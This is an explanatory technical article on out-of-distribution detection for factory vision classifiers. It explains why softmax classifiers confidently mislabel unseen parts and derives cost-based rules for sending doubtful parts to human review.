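# Out-of-distribution detection in industrial vision: why a classifier should send unseen parts to human review

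## What a vision classifier does on a production line, and what counts as an unseen part

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs from sources that a machine-learning model's training data did not represent. In a factory, the inputs are usually camera images and the model is usually a classifier, which assigns each image to one type on a fixed list. Plants use classifiers to sort screws, grain and shredded electronics, and to identify failure patterns on silicon wafers. A classifier assigns a listed type even to an object that belongs to none of them, and the machinery downstream then handles the object as that type. OOD detection gives the plant a chance to catch such objects and send them to a person before that happens.

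### From the camera to the chute

The hardware is much the same from plant to plant. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that moves the part (such as a conveyor belt or robotic arm), lights, cameras or other sensors, and a trained model that processes the images. On the electronic-waste line in *A.R.I.S* (2026), overlapping fragments lead to wrong labels, so a vibrating feeder spreads them into a single layer on a belt that runs at about 1.2 metres per second.

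Software then finds the part in the camera frame, cuts out the patch around it and resizes the patch to the fixed pixel dimensions the network accepts. Resizing discards the part's real size, which doesn't matter for telling a gear from a bracket but matters a lot for telling a small screw from a large one.

The network itself is a long chain of arithmetic whose weights the engineers have fitted to labelled example images. It ends in one raw score, the logit, for each class on the list. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ of n classes into probabilities:

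pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit doesn't change them. The label is the class with the highest probability.

This example uses a hypothetical sorting station and illustrative figures. The station's classifier has five known types: M14 screws, M20 screws, gears, brackets and flanges. Every day 100,000 parts pass the camera, and 100 of them belong to none of these types. When a gear passes, the network computes logits of 6.0 for gear, 2.0 for flange, 1.0 for bracket, 0.5 for the M20 screw and 0 for the M14 screw. After the softmax, gear has a probability of 96.9%, flange has 1.8%, and the other three share the remaining 1.3%. The station's controller receives the label "gear" and opens the gate to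 the gear chute.

In *Low-Cost Machine Vision System for Sorting Green Lentils (Lens Culinaris)* (2025), the label instead triggers five air nozzles at the end of the belt, which separate the defective grains from the rest. Cheng and colleagues put the usual speed requirement at 20 to 30 frames per second or more. At 1.2 metres per second, a part covers the metre between a camera and a gate in about 0.8 seconds, which is too short for a person to look at a picture and decide. A station that includes human review therefore has to either divert doubtful parts to a side tray or let them pass and keep their images for later.

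### Why the list of types is never complete

The five probabilities at the station sum to 1 whatever lies under the camera, and there is no sixth output for "none of these". This design rests on the closed-set assumption, which *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the classes being known in advance and matching those in the training data. A closed-set classifier must answer with one of its training classes. A part is known if its type is among those classes and unseen otherwise. "Unseen" refers only to the training images, so the camera may still have a clear view of an unseen part.

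A factory satisfies the assumption somewhat better than a public road does, because the plant decides what goes on the belt. But the plant also keeps changing what it makes and buys, while the classifier stays as it was when the engineers trained it.

Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, describe an ordinary case. Large firms stock thousands of different items, and some use cameras to identify them because barcodes don't always work. Some parts are too small for a label, and others come out of disassembled machines with the label dirty or torn. The classifier may then be shown a part that was developed after its training or that a different department manages. To imitate this, Thuy and Benoit trained networks on computer-generated images of five parts from a truck cabin, then showed them ten other parts from logistics picking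 stations, for which every answer the networks could give was wrong.

New variants of existing parts are harder still. *CALIPER* (Gupta, Tao and Choi, 2026) notes that industrial inventories are full of screws, nuts and gears that share shape, material and colour by design, and that new variants arrive after the recognition system is already in use. An unseen part that resembles the known classes is a near OOD input. A far OOD input, such as a cigarette end among almonds, does not resemble them. Far OOD objects are a particular concern for food producers. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), whose images were taken on a prototype sorting machine, lists foreign matter passing as good product among the consequences of a wrong label.

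When a classifier's classes are types of defect, the production process itself can create new ones. Chipmakers summarise the electrical tests on a wafer as a small map, and the pattern of failed chips on the map often points to the tool or step at fault. Zhao, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Online Open-World Wafer Defect Discovery using Hyperdimensional Computing*, note that a classifier with a fixed list of patterns has no label for the pattern that a new process failure leaves. New process steps and circuit layouts often introduce new defects, according to *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025).

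A plant can overlook this problem for a long time because unseen parts barely change the overall accuracy. Suppose the classifier in the example labels 98% of its 99,900 known parts correctly. All 100 unseen parts get wrong labels, which lowers the accuracy for the whole day from 98.0% to 97.9%.

### Four cases that look alike from the control room

A doubtful image can have quite different causes, and the right response differs with them. At the illustrative station they look like this:

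| Case | Example | Is the right type on the list? | Main field of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen part | A spacer from another department | No | OOD detection, open-set recognition |
| Shifted image | A gear under a failing lamp | Yes | Domain generalisation; sometimes OOD detection |
| Ambiguous known part | A screw that could be M14 or M20 | Yes, but two types fit | Classification with a reject option |
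| Known product with a defect | A gear with a chipped tooth | Yes | Anomaly detection |

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual classification of these fields, which is based on the difference between two kinds of change. In a semantic shift, the set of part types changes, as when spacers appear on a belt of gears and screws. In a covariate shift, the types stay the same and only the look of the images changes.

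Mainstream OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift while keeping the classifier accurate on the known types. Open-set recognition has the same goal, and Yang and colleagues consider the two effectively the same problem, tested differently. Researchers in open-set recognition usually hide some classes of a dataset during training, while those in OOD detection usually train on one dataset and use a different one as the unknown. This difference matters somewhat in a factory because hidden classes from the same dataset resemble a new screw variant, while a different dataset resembles a piece of rubbish on the belt.

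Papers differ on whether shifted images count as OOD. Thuy and Benoit keep them separate from OOD data. Li and colleagues list changes of lighting or weather as one kind of OOD input, and Krumpl and colleagues include camera failures and corrupted images in their tests of OOD detectors. Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial, with good reason, because the neighbouring field of domain generalisation tries to make classifiers label exactly such images correctly. Both approaches make sense at the station, depending on how bad the image is. A gear should still go in the gear chute if the lamp has dimmed a little, but the system should raise an alarm if half the sensor is dead.

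The ambiguous part is different because the classifier may have had plenty of training images of both candidates. Gupta and colleagues used two 3D-printed screws, in M14 and M20 style, whose dimensions differ by a factor of about 1.4. After cropping and resizing, a view of the M14 screw was about as similar to views of the M20 screw as to other views of the M14. For such a screw, the illustrative network might produce logits of 5.0 and 4.9 for the two screw types and 0 for the rest, which the softmax turns into 52% and 47%. More photographs of the same kind would not separate the pair, but when Gupta and colleagues added size estimates from a depth camera, accuracy on the two screws rose by up to 37.4 percentage points.

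A type classifier that labels the chipped gear "gear" is correct, but the gear still should not go to a customer. Anomaly detection deals with this by treating all normal items as one group and looking for any departure from it, without needing to name the type. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe it as the more common setting for industrial defects, since abnormal items are rare there and normal ones have much in common. Whether a defect counts as an unseen class depends on the classifier's labels. A new kind of crack is a defect on a known part when the labels are part types, while a new failure pattern is an unseen class for a wafer classifier whose labels are failure patterns.

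### Flags, misses and a confusing convention

A classifier does not have to label every image. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines a model that returns either the predicted label or a special symbol that means "no prediction". Withholding a label is called abstention or rejection. Factories also use "rejected" for parts they discard, but here a rejected part is waiting for someone to look at it. The model may abstain because two or more known classes fit the image about equally well (ambiguity rejection) or because no known class may fit (novelty rejection).

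Systems usually detect unseen parts with a novelty score, a number computed for each image that should be higher for unseen parts than for known ones. The plant picks a threshold, and when a score exceeds it, the system flags the part, meaning it withholds the automatic label and sends the part or its image to review.

The false-flag rate is the share of known parts that the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of unseen parts that it accepts and gives a known label. Raising the threshold lowers the false-flag rate but raises the miss rate. A flag on the gear under the failing lamp counts as a false flag because the gear is a known part, even though the flag might be useful to the maintenance crew.

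Most of the OOD literature counts images from the known classes as "positive", although most people would expect a detector of unseen parts to count unseen parts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) follows this convention, so a true positive is a known part that the system accepts, and a false positive is an unseen part that it accepts. The paper's false positive rate is therefore the miss rate, and its true positive rate is 100% minus the false-flag rate.

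The most common metric, FPR95, is the share of unseen parts the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of known parts. Krumpl and colleagues argue for adding FPR99, which sets the threshold to accept 99%, because rejecting 5% of good material is unacceptable in most real applications.

Some papers use the other convention. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the OOD examples are the positives, and the false positive rate is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches a given share of the OOD images. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that refer to one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so.

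Mixing up the two conventions makes a large difference. Suppose a supplier quotes an FPR95 of 40% for the illustrative station. Under the common convention, the system flags 5% of the known parts, or 4,995 a day, and lets 40 of the 100 unseen parts through. That system might be worth having. Under the other convention, it catches 95 of the 100 unseen parts but also flags 40% of the known ones, or 39,960 a day, which is far more than the reviewers could handle.

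Another common metric, the AUROC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate), avoids this problem because it is the same whichever group counts as positive. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unseen part has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known part, so random guessing would score 50%. But it averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't measure performance at the single threshold a station uses.

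The proportion of unseen parts also affects any figure that pools known and unseen parts, such as the accuracy on all the images that the system accepts. Two thirds of the images in Thuy and Benoit's combined test show unseen parts, compared with one in a thousand at the illustrative station. This difference does not by itself change the false-flag rate, which covers only known parts, or the miss rate, which covers only unseen parts.

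## Why a closed-set classifier names parts it has never seen

### Softmax only compares the classes

Suppose a spacer, a steel ring from another department, reaches the camera at the illustrative station. Of the five known types, it looks most like a flange. The network computes logits of 9 for flange, 4 for gear, 3 for bracket, 2 for the M20 screw and 1 for the M14 screw. The softmax turns these into 99.0% for flange, 0.7% for gear and almost nothing for the rest. The spacer's 99.0% is higher than the 96.9% that the genuine gear got in the earlier example.

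Subtracting 6 from every logit leaves 3, −2, −3, −4 and −5. The flange logit is now a third of what it was and the other four are negative, yet flange still gets 99.0% because the differences between the logits haven't changed.

The 99.0% therefore means that flange fits the image much better than the other four types do, but it doesn't show whether flange fits well. The energy score, a novelty score computed from the logits, preserves their overall level, which the softmax removes.

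The top probability is low only when two or more logits are close together, as with the screw that could be M14 or M20, so a threshold on this probability mainly rejects ambiguous inputs. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, also distinguish between rejecting uncertain predictions and rejecting unknown classes. They found that only a small fraction of unknown images get a low probability for every class.

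Training does not correct this. Engineers usually train the classifier by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which for each image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, so the loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others. Every training image shows a known part, so the loss never penalizes a wide gap between logits on an unseen part such as a spacer.

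The overall level of the logits carries some information in practice. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, compared the largest logit with the largest softmax probability as a way to tell known classes from new ones. The logit did better on all five of their datasets, though only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points of AUROC.

### Scaling an image until the network is certain

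*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a network can be almost certain about inputs far from anything it was trained on. The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, common units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. If all the values of almost any input are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the probability the network gives to one class approaches 100%. The theorem requires, roughly, that no two classes' scores depend on the input in exactly the same way, and normally trained networks almost certainly meet this condition.

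The proof depends on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. A ReLU switches when the input crosses into a neighbouring region, where the logits follow a different linear function. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it.

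Multiplying x by a growing α moves the input outwards along a straight line. The line crosses a finite number of region boundaries and then stays in one region. There, each logit has the form αsᵢ + aᵢ, where the slope sᵢ and the constant aᵢ are fixed, so the gap between the top two logits grows linearly with α. With two classes, slopes of 0.5 and 0.3, and constants of zero, the gap is 2 at α = 10 and 10 at α = 50, so the top probability rises from 88.1% to 99.995%.

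Dividing all the logits by a constant only delays this, but some network designs avoid it. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each image, keeps the logits bounded.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs with a bounded range, such as camera images, whose pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. A sensor that receives too much light just outputs 1. When the researchers scaled up images of random noise, a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) typically reached 99.9% confidence at a factor of 8.1, far outside the valid range. They then clipped the scaled images back to valid values, and on all four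 training datasets more than 98% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. But clipping at a factor of 8.1 sets about 88% of the values in a noise image to the maximum, so the image looks like a badly overexposed photograph with a few dark specks rather than a photograph of a spacer.

Their tests on ordinary photographs are more relevant to a factory. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence in its top class was 94.9% for images of known classes and 74% to 80% for photographs from four other datasets. This drop was too small to be of much use. A threshold that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted 67% to 78% of the unfamiliar ones.

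Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The miss rate fell from 78.3% to 11.8% on photographs of house numbers, which are far OOD inputs for this network. It barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.1%, on CIFAR-100, a near OOD dataset of other animals, vehicles and objects photographed in much the same style as the training images. Overconfidence far from the training data is therefore a poor explanation for errors on near inputs such as new screw variants.

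### Features the network never learned

The layers before the logits turn the image into a list of numbers called features, many of which are large when some visual pattern is present and near zero when it is absent. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features. Training shapes the features to separate the known classes, so a pattern that doesn't help separate them may have no feature.

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that detectors based on the largest logit work mainly because a new object lacks familiar features, not because they detect anything new in it. An object of a new class tends to activate fewer of the features that support a known class, so its largest logit is lower. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of the known classes activated about 10 features above a set level, compared with 6 for images of the other four classes.

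They also checked whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background by blurring outlined objects in photographs and recording which features changed. They could then split the drop in the largest logit for a new object by kind of feature. In the photograph with the strongest novelty signal, the loss of features that normally support the class lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally count against the class when the object is missing lowered it by another 1.1, and all other kinds contributed less than 0.2 in total. Across all 857 photographs of new objects, the missing supportive features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

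If the hypothesis is right, hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, which is close to random guessing. A gear half covered by another part at a sorting station could therefore trigger a false flag. Conversely, Dietterich and Guyer expect detection to fail when a new object shares an image with a familiar one, because the familiar one activates all the usual features, so a foreign clip stuck to a gear could pass as a gear.

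The spacer scores 99.0% because its round outline and central hole activate features that the network learned from flanges. The network may have no feature for what distinguishes the spacer from a flange, such as a groove around the rim. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confuse new classes with similar known ones at high confidence.

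Two experiments provide less direct support for the claim that networks fail to register patterns they haven't learned. In one, Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 classes from CIFAR-100 and another on the same 10 plus 80 extra classes, then tested both on 10 classes neither had seen. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, presumably because the second network had to learn richer features.

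Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure the unlearned part of an image directly. They used a type of network whose computation for a given image can be summarised as one set of weights on the input. The less those weights line up with the image, the more of it the network has left unexplained. Adding this measure to a familiarity score cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. But on MVTec, a collection of images of industrial defects, the combined score reached an AUROC of 89.3%, while PatchCore, an existing method that compares small patches of the image, reached 99.1%.

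### Why good calibration does not help

A supplier may reply that its classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the parts it labels with 90% confidence have the right label. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups test images by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. *CSI* (2020) treats this kind of calibration and the detection of OOD inputs as separate goals with separate measures.

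A calibration test on known parts contains no spacers, so it can't measure how the classifier handles them. Even a test on every part that crosses the belt would give nearly the same result, because only one part in a thousand is unseen.

Temperature scaling, the standard repair, doesn't change much either. It divides every logit by one constant, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on known images. With a constant of 2, the spacer's probability of being a flange drops from 99.0% to 84.7%, while the probability for the genuine gear drops from 96.9% to 75.1%. The spacer's probability is still higher, so any threshold on the top probability that accepts the gear also accepts the spacer. Rashid and colleagues likewise conclude that calibration methods do not resolve overconfidence on OOD data.

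### A test on unfamiliar gearbox parts

Most of these experiments use photographs of animals and everyday objects. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, ran a related test on machine parts. Remanufacturers take worn products apart and have to decide which components they can use again. The team photographed 46 components from two car transmissions and labelled 15,588 image patches as OK or not OK. They then divided the same images into training and test sets in four ways:

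- at random, so that both sets contained images of every part;
- by camera set-up, so that the test images could show the other side of a gear tooth;
- by part, so that the test parts were new to the network;
- by category, so that a whole kind of component was new, such as the splines or the synchroniser collars.

Every fully trained network had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 96% on the random split, but average scores fell to between 63% and 71% on the split by category. Newer and larger networks did no better than older ones. A plant that tested its inspection system only on a random sample of its own images would have seen only the higher scores.

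Bauer and colleagues suspected that the networks were classifying images partly by component instead of by damage, because most components were either mostly OK or mostly not OK. They added a contrastive regularisation term to the loss, which trains the network to produce similar features for images with the same label, whatever component they show, and different features for images with different labels. On the split by category, the average F1 score of one standard network rose from about 71% to 76%. Most of the gain came from one category, synchroniser bodies. Scores for splines remained poor, and those for synchroniser collars and rings fell by about one point.

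This test is easier than the spacer problem in one important way. Its labels describe condition, so a worn spline has a correct label even if the network wasn't trained on splines. Better features can help the network predict that label. A type classifier with no class for spacers has no correct label to predict, and contrastive regularisation can't add one.

Bauer and colleagues also leave to later work whether confidence fell along with accuracy on the new components, but they did find individual images that the network got wrong with high confidence. Maps of the image regions that influenced the output suggested two causes. Sometimes the network didn't respond to visible wear at all, which fits the familiarity hypothesis. In other cases it treated something harmless, such as the rough surface of a cast part, as a defect.

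### Would an "other" class solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to add a sixth class called "other" and train it on pictures of miscellaneous objects. Research papers also call this a garbage, background, reject or "none" class. If the spacer gets an "other" logit of 11 alongside its original five logits, the softmax gives "other" 88.0% and flange 11.9%, and the station can send the part to review. If the "other" logit is only 3, flange still gets 98.7%. The remedy works only if the training pictures have taught the network to give a high "other" logit to parts like this one.

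Good evidence supports adding an explicit reject class. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) recommend one in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* because networks trained to give every class equal probability on OOD images can still be highly confident far from the training data. Rashid and colleagues trained a reject class on 300,000 random images. For a CIFAR-10 network, it cut the average miss rate on six OOD test sets from 51.1% to 5.7%, with 95% of known images accepted.

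Four of those six sets were easy to tell from CIFAR-10, since they consisted of noise, house numbers and classrooms. CIFAR-100 was harder. But the miss rate averaged 5.7% over the six sets, so it can't have been above about 34% on CIFAR-100, and the extra class probably helped there too. This is probably because 300,000 random images include many of the same animals and objects. No such collection exists for the parts a particular factory might receive next year.

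In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested this difference with photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They trained networks with and without an "other" class. They then measured detection separately for new photographs of the classes that had served as "other" in training and for photographs of classes absent from training. They scored each photograph by the largest probability that the network gave to any known class.

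| Known classes | Never-seen classes | AUROC for classes used as "other", without → with the extra class | AUROC for never-seen classes, without → with the extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Devices, vehicles, food | 78% → 96% | 88% → 89% |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 70% → 86% | 77% → 76% |
| A mixture | Similar to the known classes | 74% → 84% | 80% → 81% |

The extra class made a large difference for the kinds of object it had covered in training and almost none for the rest. Bendale and Boult had expected this limit, noting that developers can train an "other" class on the unknown objects they already know about, but that nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown object.

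In this test, the class also lowered accuracy on the known classes by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. At the illustrative station, a drop of one percentage point would mean 999 more wrong labels a day, ten times the number of unseen parts.

Bisgin and colleagues got better results from the same miscellaneous photographs without an extra class. They trained the network to spread its probability equally over the known classes for each of these photographs. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the AUROC for unseen classes from 88% to 97%, from 77% to 82% and from 80% to 83%. The improvement was smallest where the new classes resembled the known ones. Vernekar and colleagues' objection to this kind of training concerns inputs far from the training data, so it matters less for ordinary photographs of parts.

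Whichever method a plant uses, its choice of outlier images matters. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the observation that these images are most useful for training when they resemble the known classes. The images also mustn't contain any known objects. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) describes this as exceedingly difficult for datasets with a thousand or more classes, but a station with five part types can manage it. Pictures of discontinued screws would probably help the station more than pictures of cigarette ends, provided they don't include any current M14 screws.

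## When sending a part to review costs less than guessing

None of the station's five labels fits the spacer, so any label the classifier guesses will be wrong. A reviewer can answer "none of these", though the review takes some working time.

The plant can't send only unseen parts to review, because it doesn't know which ones they are. Of every 1,000 parts on the belt, 999 are known parts that the classifier usually labels correctly, so many reviews will change nothing. The plant has to weigh the cost of those reviews against the damage from the wrong labels it would otherwise accept.

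### What abstention is for

The most direct benefit of review is higher accuracy on the parts the system still labels itself. In an example from Dietterich's *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a classifier of handwritten digits rejected any digit whose top probability fell below a threshold. It labeled 99.87% of the accepted digits correctly, but it rejected a third of all the digits.

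Average accuracy is a poor guide when a few mistakes do far more harm than the rest, and abstention can keep those harmful mistakes from going further. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) describes this imbalance in a sorting plant. Wrongly removing a healthy kernel wastes some product or requires a second inspection, while wrongly accepting a defective one can lower the value of the lot and may let rot or fungal contamination into food.

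Flags also help a plant notice that something new has arrived. The first spacer on the belt may be one of 500 in a delivery, and a reviewer who recognises it can have the rest taken off the line.

### Chow's rule for known parts

The theory of abstention began with machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected cost when poor printing or equipment noise had corrupted some characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other under the best rule.

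Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1, and a review costs 0.05 and always gives the right answer. If the most likely type has probability p, accepting its label costs 1 − p on average. The system should send the part to review when 1 − p is greater than 0.05. In general, the threshold on the chance of error is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. A plant that pays €0.20 for a review and loses €4 on a mislabelled part would also have a threshold of 0.05.

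Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, shows why no other threshold does better. Let E(t) be the share of all parts that the system accepts and mislabels at threshold t, and R(t) the share it flags. Raising t slightly releases some parts from review, and each of them has a chance t of carrying a wrong label. The two rates therefore change together:

E′(t) = −t · R′(t)

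At t = 0.05, each released part saves 0.05 in review costs and adds 0.05 in expected error costs, so the plant breaks even. Releasing more parts would reduce the total cost at a lower threshold and increase it at a higher one.

At the illustrative station, the gear has a top probability of 96.9% and a 3.1% chance of error, so the system accepts it. The screw that could be M14 or M20 has a 48% chance of error and goes to review. Both decisions are sensible. But the spacer has a top probability of 99.0% and seems to have only a 1% chance of error, so Chow's rule accepts it as a flange.

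The cost assigned to a review has to be realistic. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of power-line inspection, points out that if abstention costs nothing, a model can lower its apparent risk without limit by abstaining. With a review cost of zero, Chow's rule flags every part about which there is any doubt.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a surface-defect classifier that sends an image to a person when its top probability is below 90%. This is Chow's threshold when a review costs a tenth as much as an error. In the test, 237 of the 270 images (87.78%) went to review, including the two that the classifier got wrong. Both errors were among the 14 images with a probability below 60%. The classifier labelled the other 223 reviewed images correctly, although their average probability was only about 80%. At a tenth of an error each, the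 reviews cost as much as 23.7 errors and prevented two. With accurate probabilities, most of those 223 images would have been above the threshold.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Chow assumed that every part belongs to one of the known classes, so ambiguity was the only reason to abstain. Dalitz credits Dubuisson and Masson with naming this kind of rejection an ambiguity reject and adding a distance reject for inputs far from all the training examples. Distance rejection is now more commonly called novelty rejection, as in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025).

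A threshold on the classifier's probabilities may catch some unseen parts as well as ambiguous ones, but Dalitz calls that only a side effect. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) show in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that such a threshold can fail badly even when the probabilities are exactly right for known parts.

Suppose that among images that look like the spacer's, 98% show an unseen part, 1.98% show a flange and 0.02% show another known type. A classifier trained only on known parts can at best learn the proportions within the 2% that show known parts, so it gives flange a probability of 1.98/2, or 99%. It gives the same probability to a second image if 99% of the images that look like it show a flange and none show an unseen part. No threshold on that probability can separate the two images, although only the spacer's should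 go to review.

A higher probability from the classifier can even be a reason to send a part to review. Suppose a certain kind of image shows a flange 20% of the time. If the other 80% show other known types, the classifier gives flange a probability of 20%. If 79% show unseen parts and only 1% show other known types, it gives flange 20/21, or about 95%.

Rejecting an ambiguous input is easily mistaken for rejecting an unfamiliar one. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) keep every label whose probability passes a limit set for that class. With two possible labels, their system sends a case to a person if it keeps both or neither. They interpret keeping neither as a sign of atypical or OOD input. But the two probabilities sum to 1, so both can fall short only when neither is very high, which also means the input is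 ambiguous. For an input like the spacer, with 99% for one label, the system would normally keep only that label and pass the part without review.

### A rule that covers both

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's cost comparison to a mixture of known and unseen inputs. Their rule uses these quantities for an image x:

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
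|---|---|---|
| r(x) | Expected error cost of the best label, if the part is known | 0.01 |
| g(x) | How many times more common such an image is among unseen parts than among known ones (the likelihood ratio) | Varies |
| π | Share of unseen parts on the belt | 0.001 |
| ε₁ | Cost of reviewing a known part | 0.05 |
| ε₂ | Cost of giving an unseen part a known label | 10 |
| ε₃ | Cost of reviewing an unseen part | 0.05 |

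In Chow's rule, r(x) is the probability of error when all errors cost 1. Otherwise, r(x) is the sum of each possible mistake's cost multiplied by its probability. The best label has the lowest total, and it may not be the most probable label.

The expected cost for the whole belt is a sum over images, so the plant can minimise it by choosing the cheaper action for each image separately. Let k(x) be how often an image like x occurs among known parts, and u(x) how often it occurs among unseen parts, so that g(x) = u(x)/k(x). Known parts with this image make up (1 − π)·k(x) of the belt, and unseen parts with this image make up π·u(x). The two actions then contribute these costs:

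Accept: (1 − π)·k(x)·r(x) + π·u(x)·ε₂

Review: (1 − π)·k(x)·ε₁ + π·u(x)·ε₃

Accepting is cheaper when the first line is smaller than the second. Dividing both lines by (1 − π)·k(x) and moving the terms with g(x) to one side gives the rule. The system should accept the label if

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) < ε₁

and flag the part if the left side is larger. If the two sides are equal, either choice costs the same. An image that never occurs among known parts has an infinite g(x) and always goes to review.

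The first term on the left covers ambiguity and the second covers novelty. The factor π/(1 − π) · g(x) is the odds that this image shows an unseen part, and ε₂ − ε₃ is what the plant saves by reviewing such a part instead of labelling it. If π is zero, the second term disappears and Chow's rule remains. Narasimhan and colleagues derive an equivalent rule, which also reduces to a threshold on g(x) alone when only unseen parts matter.

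### Working out the cut-off

The spacer's 99.0% gives r = 0.01, which leaves 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 for the novelty term. With ε₂ = 10, that term is 9.95 × 0.001001 × g, or about 0.00996 × g, which reaches 0.04 when g is about 4. The station should flag any part with r = 0.01 whose image is more than about four times as common among unseen parts as among known ones.

At that cut-off, the part has only a 0.4% chance of being unseen, or one in 250. Reviewing 250 such parts to find one spacer costs about the same as accepting them all. Accepting them costs 10 for the spacer and 0.01 for each of the other 249, or 12.49 in total. Reviewing them costs 12.50.

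The cut-off depends heavily on how much damage an unseen part does. If mislabelling an unseen part costs no more than any other wrong label, ε₂ is 1 and the cut-off rises to about 42. At that point the image has about a 4% chance of showing an unseen part, and the classifier has about a 1% chance of mislabelling a known part, so the total chance of a wrong label is 5%. This is Chow's threshold again, with unseen parts now counted among the errors. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats abstention similarly, as a test of whether an image is more typical of correctly or wrongly labelled inputs, regardless of their resemblance to the training data. This approach is simpler, but it isn't enough for a plant where a spacer among the flanges costs ten times as much as a gear among the brackets.

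The cut-off depends just as much on the share of unseen parts. With ε₂ = 10, it rises from 4 to about 40 if only one part in 10,000 is unseen. If one part in 100 is unseen, the cut-off falls to 0.4, and the system should flag even some images that are more typical of known parts than of unseen ones.

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, an assumption that *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes explicitly. Singh and colleagues add the reviewer's error rate, multiplied by the cost of an error, to the cost of review. *DocHRL* (2026), on sorting documents, includes a similar term. If reviewers at the station mislabel 20% of unseen parts at a cost of 10 each, ε₃ becomes 0.05 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.05. The cut-off rises only from 4 to about 5, because review still prevents most of the damage.

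Mistakes on known parts matter much more. If reviewers give the wrong label to 1% of the known parts they see, at a cost of 1 each, ε₁ rises from 0.05 to 0.06. This also moves the cut-off to about 5, since nearly all the parts near it are known.

| Case | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | Flag when g exceeds | Chance of an unseen part at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly unseen parts, perfect reviewers | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.4% |
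| Unseen parts cost the same as other errors | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 42 | 4.0% |
| Reviewers mislabel 20% of unseen parts | 0.05 | 10 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| Reviewers mislabel 1% of known parts | 0.06 | 10 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.5% |

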